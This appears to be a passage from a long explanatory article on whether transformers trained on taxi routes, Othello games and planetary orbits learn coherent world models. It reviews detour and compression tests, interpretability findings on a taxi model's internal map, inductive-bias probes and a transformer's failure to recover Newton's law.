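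A model with a perfect map might still make occasional slips, which could produce some false streets. About 20% of the random-walk model's routes contained an error, so as a control the researchers took correct routes, changed the label of one turn in 20% of them and ran the same algorithm. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the model's was, which shows that the model's errors are not just random slips.

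That rules out one way a model with an accurate map could produce these results, but others remain. A model that has an accurate map but loses track of its position will make a series of related mistakes, and the control has no errors of this kind. The invented streets also depend partly on the algorithm, which has to decide where each impossible turn leads. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes at all. Beckmann and colleagues later found an accurate map inside the same model and traced its errors to losing track of its position.

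The random pairs were also harder than the trips in the training data. Only 65% to 80% of the models' routes between these pairs were valid, depending on the model, compared with more than 95% on familiar kinds of trips. When the researchers repeated the exercise with pairs drawn as in training, the models made errors less often, but the maps built from 50,000 routes were still incoherent.

### Forcing the taxi off its route

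The detour test shows whether any of this affects navigation. The model gets an origin and a destination and proposes one turn at a time. At each turn, the testers override the proposal with a fixed probability. A random detour substitutes a randomly chosen legal turn, and an adversarial detour substitutes the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Every detour leaves a route to the destination within the 100-turn limit, so a navigator with the true map would complete every trip.

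The table shows the share of valid trips at each detour probability.

| Model and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
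| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path model's result at a 1% detour rate is worse than it looks, because its test trips average about 39 turns and only about 32% of them include any detour. The share of valid trips still fell by 30 percentage points with random detours and 33 with adversarial ones, so a single forced turn usually ruined the trip. We would expect this from something like the rule predictor, whose rules cover little beyond the routes it was trained on. On ordinary trips, the probe could read the taxi's position from this model's activity 91% of the time, but the model still usually failed to recover from one forced turn.

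The random-walk model, by contrast, still completed 97% of its trips when the testers replaced half of its turns at random. It began to fail seriously only when they overrode three-quarters of its turns, completing 74% of trips with random detours and about half with adversarial ones. Teoh and colleagues trained the model for longer and raised the figure for random detours to 85%, measured on pairs of points unlike those in training. When Beckmann and colleagues re-ran the adversarial test with three-quarters of turns overridden, the random-walk model completed 63% of trips, the shortest-path model 0.0% and the noisy model 0.2%.

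A forced turn is much less unusual for the random-walk model, because its training routes constantly wander and double back. Its success at moderate detour rates therefore does not prove that it has a perfect map. But the model still has to track its position after turns it did not generate and reach the destination from there, which a set of memorised routes could not do for 4,580 intersections.

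### What popular accounts left out

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that detours "caused all the navigation models to fail". It quotes Vafa as saying that accuracy drops from nearly 100% to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". It also reports that transformers trained on random sequences formed more accurate world models.

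The 67% is the shortest-path model's score in the paper's first version, in a test that overrides 1% of the turns with random detours. The random-walk model scored 99% in the same test. The detours don't close any streets, so the model can use the same street later in the trip.

PC Gamer, in *New MIT study shows what you already knew about AI*, repeated the 67% quote and wrote that performance "plummeted" with detours. In an IBM article, *How smart is machine intelligence?*, Brodsky wrote that the models "crash spectacularly when faced with simple detours". Both descriptions fit the two models trained on shortest paths, but they are wrong for the random-walk model except at detour rates that no driver would encounter.

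The omission matters because these articles use the taxi result as evidence about language models in general. The study shows that two networks of the same size and design, both trained to predict the next turn, can differ completely in how they handle a detour.

### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to the championship and synthetic versions of OthelloGPT. To find boards that different games can reach, they simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that occurred in at least two of them.

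| Model | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model scores nearly perfectly on every measure. This fits the evidence from probes and edits that it represents the board, and also shows that the local rules inside OthelloGPT do not prevent coherent behaviour.

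The championship model failed the compression test on almost every pair of openings that led to the same board. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so the distinction test is unfair to this model, as it is to the shortest-path taxi model. The boards also came from random games, which differ from championship play. Neither point explains a compression score of zero very well, though some of the failures may involve moves close to the 1% threshold.

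The detour test confirms the difference between the championship and synthetic models. Both played only legal games when they chose their own moves. With random detours at a rate of 1%, the championship model completed 66% of its games legally, and at 10% it completed only 5%. The synthetic model completed at least 97% legally at every rate up to 50%, and its lowest score under adversarial detours was 96%.

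The championship model recovers from a forced move slightly more often than the shortest-path taxi model recovers from a forced turn. If each move has a 1% chance of being forced, about 45% of 60-move games would include at least one forced move. Only 34% of games failed, so the model recovered in some of them, but most games with a forced move still ended in an illegal move.

### Finite and deterministic worlds

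The tests work only where the world is a deterministic finite automaton and the testers know its rules. They need the rules to find two routes that lead to the same state and to determine which continuations are legal from there. Street maps and board games meet these conditions, but the tests don't apply where the same action can have several outcomes, or where nobody can list the states, which is true of most of what people write about. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to deterministic finite automata as the main limitation of their work. They suspect that the ideas behind compression and distinction carry over to richer settings. As a first step, they gave language models small seating puzzles, where the possible states are still easy to list.

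The tests use only a model's outputs, so researchers can apply them without knowing how the model works internally, but they can't tell from a failure alone what caused it.

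## Inside the taxi model: a faithful map, unreliably used

Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk model's internals to find out why its directions imply impossible streets. They reported in September 2026 that the model, which they call TaxiGPT, contains an accurate street map, and they traced most of its illegal moves to errors in tracking the taxi's position. Using the same methods, they found much less of a map in the two models trained on shortest paths.

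### Intersections

The researchers recorded TaxiGPT's residual stream on many rides and grouped the recordings by the taxi's true intersection. They subtracted the overall average from each group's average to get one "feature" vector per intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average recording was closest to the current recording.

At layer 18 of 48, this reading was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a trained linear probe. The method also worked almost everywhere in the city. In a separate test covering 4,497 locations where streets meet, it was right on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of the intersections, and on 78% of visits for the worst one.

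The features also reflect the layout of Manhattan. A linear readout fitted to 80% of the intersections accounted for 98.8% of the variation in latitude and longitude across the other 20%, compared with about half for an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues do not show that the model uses this layout.

None of this could settle the question, because Vafa and colleagues' probe had already found the current intersection 99% of the time. The new evidence comes from editing the position and observing what the model does.

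### Teleporting the taxi

Suppose two intersections, X and T, are both one move from the destination, but the taxi has to go east from X and north from T. When the taxi reached X, the researchers edited the activity at layer 11, subtracting the feature for X and adding the feature for T. If the model uses this representation of position, it should now output north, although its input still places the taxi at X.

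With the edit, the model chose the move from T in 93.0% of 200 test cases. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8.0% of cases when the researchers used the features of random intersections instead. In a larger run of 24,877 cases, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of the 4,202 intersections that the test could cover, and more than half the time for 94.0% of them. The average probability of the right move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%.

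Edits along the trained probe's directions succeeded in at most 59.0% of cases, even though the probe read position almost as well. So a direction that is good for reading a fact is not always the one the network uses, which matters for the shortest-path models below.

### Streets

A map also has to include streets, and the simplest part of that is which moves are legal at each intersection. Beckmann and colleagues took each intersection's average activity at layer 31 and passed it to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. For 99.4% of intersections, the moves that received a probability above 1% were exactly the legal ones.

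A model could represent which turns are possible without representing where they lead, so the researchers ran two further tests. In the steering test, they gave the model a very short prompt and replaced everything in it except the tested move with averages, so that it described no particular ride. They inserted the feature for a starting intersection, fed in the move, and checked which of 4,516 intersection features increased most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

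The probing test used eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, trained on ordinary rides. Each probe had to predict the feature of the intersection that a move in its direction would reach, even if the taxi did not make that move. The predictions were right 89.2% of the time for starting intersections that the probes had not seen in training. Probes trained on shuffled answers scored 0.03%.

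The two tests have different weaknesses. The steering test intervenes on the model, but under artificial conditions, because the model gets only one earlier position to draw on instead of the usual many. When the researchers followed a smaller random-walk model through training, its top-five steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% in the later stages, while its probing score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. They therefore trust the probing test more, and treat a good steering score as sufficient but not necessary evidence of streets. But the probing test shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. One test misses about a tenth of the street connections and the other almost a quarter, so the researchers' description of the map as "highly faithful" fits the intersections and legal moves better than the street connections.

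### Position and direction

Using a map requires knowing where the taxi is and which way to go. TaxiGPT keeps a running estimate of its position by reading the positions it recorded at earlier moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing all of those earlier positions reduced the accuracy of the position reading from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 60.0% when the most recent position was kept and 91.7% when the last six were kept. Erasing information about which turns the taxi had made left accuracy at 99.0%. So the model updates recent positions rather than adding up the turns from the start of the ride, and older positions can help correct a mistake in the latest one.

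The model encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination as an angle in a two-dimensional plane of the residual stream, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. On new rides, the angle was off by a median of 18.1 degrees. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction and let the model drive for up to 12 moves, the taxi ended up in that direction, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

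They then removed the compass, with the following results.

| Distance to destination (moves) | 3–6 | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches destination, compass intact | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Reaches destination, compass removed | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
| Legal moves, compass removed | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

After removing the compass plane, the taxi still keeps to the streets but usually misses distant destinations. Removing a random plane of the same size has almost no effect. Making legal moves and navigating to a destination therefore depend on different parts of the network, so a test that counts only legal moves would not detect a loss of navigation.

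Another feature controls how directly the taxi drives. TaxiGPT learned from random walks, so its routes wander. Those that end at the destination are on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest route. Editing this feature reduced the ratio to 1.26, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%. The model can evidently drive far more directly than it normally does.

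### How the taxi loses its place

Beckmann and colleagues generated new rides between random pairs of origins and destinations, as in the map-drawing exercise. TaxiGPT reached the destination for 81% of the pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. The researchers trace these illegal moves to how the network stores intersections.

The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and the 4,516 intersection features lie mostly within 244 of them. At most 244 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the features have to overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The angle between an intersection's feature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees on average, an overlap (the cosine of the angle) of about two thirds. Whenever the model represents one intersection, it also partly activates the features of others.

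This does no harm as long as the true intersection is the most active. Let *s* be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, *c* its overlap with some wrong intersection, and *n* the amount that unrelated activity, or noise, adds to the wrong one. The true intersection has activation *s* and the wrong one *sc + n*, so the wrong one wins if

*n > s(1 − c)*

For an overlap of 0.38 and a signal of 430, which is typical after 10 to 30 moves in one of the tests, the noise has to favour a wrong intersection by more than 267 to cause an error. If the signal drops to 244, a margin of 151 is enough. With thousands of wrong intersections, the noise is then quite likely to favour at least one of them by that much.

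The signal is weaker when the destination is far away, when the intersection's feature overlaps with many others, and when the route so far is improbable. It normally gets stronger as a ride goes on, but noise also grows. The signal drops sharply in the worst combination, when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, probably because this almost never happened in training. The median distance from start to destination is 9 moves for training rides and 32 for random pairs. Such late and distant states make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of rides between random pairs, but they account for 57.4% of the rides that end in an illegal move.

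Failures therefore typically begin when the taxi has wandered and is still far from its destination late in the ride. The signal for its true position fades, noise makes the signal for another intersection the strongest, and the model chooses a move that would be legal there but is illegal where the taxi is.

Two experiments support this account. In the first, weakening the signal and adding noise in healthy states produced illegal moves. In the second, the researchers took another 400 healthy states and pushed the activity towards a particular wrong intersection. The preferred move became illegal in up to 48% of cases, and all of these moves were legal at the wrong intersection. Pushing towards the true intersection caused no illegal moves. If the model were a bag of unrelated rules, there would be no reason to expect its illegal moves to fit the wrong intersection.

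The reason the signal fades is less clear. Changing only the destination in the prompt, from a near one to a far one, weakened the signal in 86.5% of cases. Beckmann and colleagues suspect the model learned this adjustment but do not know what it is for.

### Why most slips are harmless

A superposition slip occurs when the feature for a wrong intersection becomes the most active. This happened in 1.52% of steps on rides between random pairs of intersections. Most slips still led to a legal move, because intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar features, which Beckmann and colleagues call "affordance packing".

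The city's intersections have 104 different sets of legal moves. The researchers averaged the features for each set and found that 91% of intersections had features closer to their own set's average than to any other set's. Each average includes the intersection being tested, which slightly inflates this figure for small sets. In a stricter test, 61.0% of intersections allowed exactly the same moves as their nearest neighbour in feature space. Chance alone would match fewer than 10%, because the most common set covers only 9.6% of intersections.

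A small error is most likely to activate a close neighbour of the true intersection, which usually allows the same moves. In the typical harmless slip, the two intersections have an overlap of 0.65 and the same legal moves, so the next move is still legal. The earlier positions then help the model recover its true location, which it did within five moves after 67.8% of slips.

The grouping seems to begin as a shortcut. Early in the training of the smaller model that the researchers tracked, the exact set of legal moves was readable for 87% of intersections, while only 9% passed the 90% test for position. The model apparently first sorts intersections by their legal moves and later learns to tell apart those in the same group. The grouping then loosens slightly but mostly remains.

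In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) treated this kind of grouping as a shortcoming, because a model that sorts positions by their legal next moves may be ignoring the positions themselves. TaxiGPT shows that a model can group positions this way and still represent the positions themselves. The objection still holds for a model that never gets past the first stage, and for any task where two places with the same exits need different answers.

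### Kinds of failure

Beckmann and colleagues classified 1,681 illegal moves from rides between random pairs.

| Type | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | The signal is so weak that the most active intersection has almost no overlap with the true one | 28.7% |
| Fatal slip | A partly overlapping intersection becomes the most active, and it shares few legal moves with the true one | 24.7% |
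| Silent slip | The true intersection is still the most active, but wrong ones beside it promote an illegal move | 23.9% |
| Give-up slip | Late in a ride and far from the destination, a feature that promotes stopping is active and position noise is high | 16.2% |
| Unlucky draw | Illegal moves have a total probability below 0.1%, but random sampling picks one | 6.0% |
| Unclassified | | 0.5% |

Clearing the noise from the representation of position removed 90% of the probability of illegal moves in silent slips, 80% in fatal slips, 74% in give-up slips and 63% in full corruption. In full corruption, strengthening the true signal worked better and removed 75%.

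The paper's summary attributes the failures to interference between overlapping intersections. That explanation fits the fatal and silent slips, about half of the total. In full corruption, according to the paper, overlap no longer explains which intersection dominates, and the position signal has become too weak. In give-up slips, suppressing the tendency to stop barely changed the probability of an illegal move, so the noise matters more than that tendency, but its source is unclear. The model therefore loses its place in nearly all the failures, but only some of them come from confusing similar intersections.

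### Detours and compression

The same account changes how to interpret two other tests that Vafa and colleagues used. In the adversarial detour test at the 75% rate, a single forced move disturbed the model's position no more than one of its own moves did. But because the forced moves were the model's least likely ones, they nearly always led away from the destination. Repeated forcing therefore kept the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, on a very improbable route, where the position signal is weak.

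Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test. In all 146 pairs, the model represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The disagreements arose later, during the long continuations that the test generates, so these failures don't show that the model took the ends of two routes for different places.

To confirm this, they fixed 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination.

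| Distance to destination (moves) | Compression score | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.000 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.817 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.400 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

The compression score fell from nearly perfect to very poor even though the routes and the model's estimate of where they ended stayed the same. So for this model, a low score mostly reflects how hard the rest of the ride is.

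A high score can also mislead. Very early in training, the smaller model scored 0.404 although only 1.8% of its rides between random pairs were legal. This is possible because the model can give the same wrong continuation for two routes.

### Repairing the position

If TaxiGPT fails because it stops representing its location correctly, supplying the correct location should help. After every move, the researchers added the true intersection's feature to the activity at layer 11. The last column below shows what fraction of the gap to a perfect score this closed.

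| Test | Before | After | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move, random pairs | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Successful trips in the detour test | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The improvement shows that the map still works where the model fails, because a model with an incoherent map would gain little from information about its position.

Even with the repair, more than a quarter of detour trips still failed, and so did about three in ten pairs of routes in the compression test. The edit strengthens the right signal without removing the noise, and it does not directly address other problems such as stopping in the wrong place. In a separate run of 10,000 detour trips without the repair, 25.6% ended in an illegal move and another 10.7% stopped somewhere other than the destination. The experimenters also supplied the taxi's position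 themselves, by following it on the real map. The test therefore establishes that losing track of the taxi's position is one cause of TaxiGPT's failures, but not that it is the only cause or that the model could correct itself.

Transformers trained on mazes can also have a usable map and still behave unreliably. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to solve small mazes, each given as a list of connections between squares, so the models had to build a new map for every maze. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates overlapping features, and found features for individual connections. Switching one on often made a model take a route through a connection that was not in the maze, though switching one off worked less well. One of the two models failed on lists with more connections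 than it had seen in training. When they added an extra connection internally instead, it still found the right route in 35% of cases, so its solving procedure could sometimes handle mazes that the model could not read from a list.

### The models trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three of the original taxi models.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
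|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection found by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Rides without an illegal move, random pairs | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

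The two shortest-path models have a working goal compass but only weakly represent their current position and how the streets connect. That may be enough on familiar kinds of trips. It would also explain why they almost never complete a trip in the severe detour test, where the direction to the goal is of little use without the current position.

Given these results, the original diagnosis of an incoherent map largely stands for the shortest-path models, whose training data are also closer to how people drive than random walks are. Beckmann and colleagues correct that diagnosis for the random-walk model.

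The 12.7% is the share of intersections that pass a strict threshold, not how often the shortest-path model encodes its position. In a separate experiment on this model, the averaging method read the position correctly in 53.9% of cases and a trained linear probe in 92.3%, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues had reported. But teleporting the taxi succeeded 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with the averages and 2.5% without an edit. Most of the information about position is in the network, but the model seems to make little use of it in the form that the probe reads.

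The row for legal moves, like the distinction test, is a little unfair to these models because they learned to avoid legal turns that lead the wrong way.

The averaging method might also miss a map that a model organises differently. In OthelloGPT, linear probes for "black" and "white" failed while probes for "mine" and "yours" succeeded. Similarly, a shortest-path model could represent its position relative to the destination. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) use the history of research on animal intelligence to warn that failing to detect a capacity does not prove it is absent. Still, if the model has a hidden map, it barely uses it after a detour. The measurements also do not explain how the shortest-path model finds the true shortest route on 97% of ordinary trips.

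### Behaviour or contents

Whether TaxiGPT "has" a map of Manhattan depends partly on the definition. TaxiGPT fails the 2024 definition of Vafa and colleagues, which is based only on a model's outputs. Li and colleagues explicitly contrasted this with their own 2025 definition, which is based on the contents of the network and which TaxiGPT easily meets. Beckmann and Queloz cite a stricter criterion, under which a representation must play a causal role in behaviour and the system must exploit it in a way that explains the system's success. The teleportation test is good evidence that TaxiGPT's representation of positions meets this criterion.

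The choice also matters for predicting what a model will do. Li and colleagues favour contents because the important question is often whether good performance can extend beyond the test data. TaxiGPT is an awkward example for them because it has the right contents but still fails in unusual states. However, its contents explain which states those are and why supplying the position helps. The two shortest-path models have much less of a map for this repair to use.

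Vafa's group does not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026, but in its 2025 paper it had already given reasons for preferring to judge models by their behaviour. The internal mechanisms of large models are hard to understand, and even a good account of them may not reflect how a model acts on new data. When a probe can read several different descriptions of the state from a network, its success doesn't show which one the network uses. Teleportation answers the last point for TaxiGPT, but nobody has examined a large language model in comparable detail.

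Behaviour is what matters to a passenger, because a driver with a good map can still make illegal turns. It also matters for the original hope of mapping a city from directions alone. Beckmann and colleagues could find the intersections inside TaxiGPT only because they already had the street map and could label every recording with the taxi's true position, so their methods would not produce a map of an unsurveyed city.

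Vafa and colleagues had also moved on from their 2024 tests. In 2025 they argued that testing a model on a single task reveals too little when people adapt such models to many tasks, so they began to examine what a trained model learns from small amounts of new data.

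## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to forecast simulated planetary orbits, then tested whether it could learn about the forces behind them from a few examples. Orbits suit this test because two very different theories forecast them well.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

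In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. With enough past positions, an astronomer can fit the ellipse and predict where the planet will be later.

Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. Two bodies with masses *m₁* and *m₂* at a distance *r* attract each other with the force

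*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

where *G* is a constant. The force changes the planet's velocity and the velocity changes its position, so repeating the calculation over many short steps traces out Kepler's ellipse. The same law also covers cannonballs, tides and flights to the Moon, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out. Vafa says there that both theories worked well for predicting planets, and that Newton's advantage was that his ideas carried over to new tasks.

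In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies. These are enough to calculate the next position, the force or the energy.

### Ten million solar systems

Each of the 10 million training sequences describes a different solar system with up to ten planets and lists the coordinates of every body at intervals of a week or six months. The stars have between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the Sun. The simulation omits the planets' pull on one another, so every path is an exact ellipse.

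The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Each bin is about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, making 25 passes through 20 billion tokens during training.

On new solar systems, the forecasts accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, their mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

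### The inductive bias probe

A finite set of examples never determines what to predict for other cases, so every learner has to fill the gaps. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill them in one way rather than another. Vafa and colleagues reason that if a trained model has a world model, it should fill the gaps according to the true state. When the number of states is finite, their inductive bias probe works as follows.

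1. Invent a task by assigning each state a random answer, 0 or 1. Sequences that lead to the same state then always have the same answer.
2. Take a fresh copy of the trained model and fine-tune it (train it further) on 100 examples of the task.
3. Record the copy's answers for other sequences.
4. Repeat this for 100 tasks and compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

Let *m(x)* be a copy's answer for sequence *x*. The probe gives two scores, averaged over tasks and pairs:

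- respecting state: how often *m(x) = m(x′)* when *x* and *x′* lead to the same state;
- distinguishing state: one minus how often *m(x) = m(x′)* when they lead to different states.

In this example, a frog starts on the first of four lily pads in a row and can move left, move right or stay. Each copy learns the answers for "right", which leads to pad 2, and "right, right", which leads to pad 3. Each of these two pads can have the answer 0 or 1, so there are four possible tasks. The table shows in how many tasks three imaginary models would give matching answers.

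| What the model goes by | "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" (both pad 2) | "Right, stay" and "right, right, stay" (pads 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The frog's position | 4 | 2 |
| The number of moves to the right | 2 | 2 |
| Which moves are legal next | 4 | 4 |

Random answers match half the time, so even the model that relies on position gives matching answers for pads 2 and 3 in half the tasks. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The position model then scores 1 on both. The model that counts moves to the right scores 0 for respecting state. The model that relies on legal moves scores 0 for distinguishing state, because pads 2 and 3 allow the same moves.

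The two scores check for the same properties as the compression and distinction tests for taxi routes, but they apply to what a model learns next instead of to its existing predictions. They also don't depend on how the model encodes the state, such as whether it represents an Othello disc as "black" or as "mine".

### Line walks and Othello

The researchers used the probe on real networks trained on walks along a line of two to five positions. On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time, but the probe scores fell as the line got longer. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from one token to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer did consistently worse than the other four designs, which all have a running memory suited to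 tracking a walk.

In Othello, the top predictions of all five designs were legal moves more than 99% of the time, but their probe scores were mostly lower than on the line. The table compares networks trained on Othello games with networks of the same design that started the new tasks from random weights. The last column shows how accurately the networks learned to tell which colour has more discs on the board.

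| Network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Transformer, trained on games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Mamba-2, random start | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Mamba-2, trained on games | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |

The transformer trained on games learned to compare the colours far better than the transformer that started from scratch, so its training must have given it useful information about the board. The probe showed no benefit from that training.

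Vafa and colleagues conclude that models with better probe scores transfer better to tasks like this one, but their published scores show the opposite. They combine the two probe scores into a ratio, respecting / (1 − distinguishing), and report the size of its correlation with accuracy on three tasks, but not the sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but all three are negative, so networks with better ratios were less accurate. One network with an extreme ratio strongly affects these correlations, but they are also negative among the five networks trained on games. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent the board, because it shows that brief training on arbitrary answers did not lead the network to use such a representation.

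Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks instead group positions by their legal moves, as seen in the taxi model. To check, they split the probe's distinguishing score. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. All five designs scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the line.

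They also fine-tuned Mamba networks, which are not transformers, to output the whole board. The networks often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They had recovered only as much of the board as they needed to predict moves. One would expect this from their training, because mistaking a disc's colour does not increase the training loss if the next moves, and those after them, stay the same.

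Such grouping doesn't rule out a fuller representation. The taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues examined has both, and OthelloGPT's middle layers represent almost the whole board. Perhaps brief fine-tuning mostly reuses the last layers, where a network that predicts moves no longer needs the whole board.

### No law of gravity

For orbits, the state is a set of continuous numbers, so the researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The target in each of the 100 tasks was a different weighted sum of the state variables. If the transformer generalised by state, its answers for two orbits would be close whenever the oracle's were. Instead, its answers often differed when the states were similar, and it often gave similar answers for very different states.

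The main version of this test was impossible to pass fully. The state includes the planet's mass, which a forecaster can't work out from the coordinates because it has almost no effect on the planet's path when the star is at least 500 times heavier. But the researchers also trained a transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave it two answers from each test orbit, and the results were still poor.

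They then fine-tuned the original transformer to predict force vectors on the orbits of the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the correct vector at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces within each orbit, so the masses didn't matter. The transformer predicted both the direction and the size of the forces poorly, while an oracle that averaged the forces at the two most similar known states predicted them well.

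In a larger test, the researchers trained the transformer to predict the strength of the force, using about 10,000 solar systems. They again supplied two of the true values from each test orbit, so only distance was left to account for. They then took five random samples of the predictions, which they called galaxies, and searched each sample for a short formula relating force to mass and distance. They used symbolic regression, which tries combinations of simple operations such as addition, multiplication and sines.

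The search found a different formula each time, such as *F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))* and *F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)*, where ∝ means "is proportional to". Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions. A smaller experiment with three large language models also gave mostly poor predictions.

Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned transformer, which computes a single function. When no short formula fits that function, the search returns whichever formula best fits the sample. So the five formulas are good evidence that the predictions follow no simple law, but they do not show that the transformer contains five laws. For the bodies with similar masses, the search returned *F ∝ m₁/exp(r)*,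 which is also wrong, although its force does weaken with distance.

### A damaged map of space

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the transformer's failure to the tokens. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but each bin starts training with its own random vector, so their vectors are initially no more alike than those of bins 1 and 7,000. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

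The original transformer had learned this only roughly. A linear probe that Liu and colleagues fitted to its token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. Broad regions were in the right order, but nearby points were jumbled, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They call this a "deal breaker" because a network that cannot measure distance cannot calculate a force that depends on it.

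They studied the problem further in small transformers trained on points moving back and forth along a line. With *D* training tokens and *V* bins, the error of the map was roughly

*1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15*

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Making the token vectors longer hardly helped beyond eight dimensions.

The poor map is a plausible cause of the failed force predictions, but Liu and colleagues did not repair the original transformer to see whether its predictions improved. They probed only the input token vectors and acknowledge that the map could exist in a nonlinear form. The transformer's forecasts were so accurate that it must have used the order of the bins in some way.

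### Two positions or a hundred

Another solution is to feed in the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because a network that outputs exact numbers makes a small error at each step and builds on it, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than tokens at every training set size.

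This still did not produce Newton's law. With 100 past positions available, linear probes could read the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the direction it points with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian world model.

They then limited the network to the last two positions. In Newton's mechanics, two are enough if the time step *Δt* is short:

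*next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²*

The first two terms continue the current motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. Two points give the network little data for fitting an ellipse, and it needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

| Past positions available | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² | Forecasts |
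|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The Keplerian network forecast better than the Newtonian one because fitting a curve to 100 points averages out their errors, while a calculation from two points passes its errors on to the next step. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have rejected the one that used Newton's law. Liu and colleagues got a network to compute the force only by withholding information that improved the forecasts.

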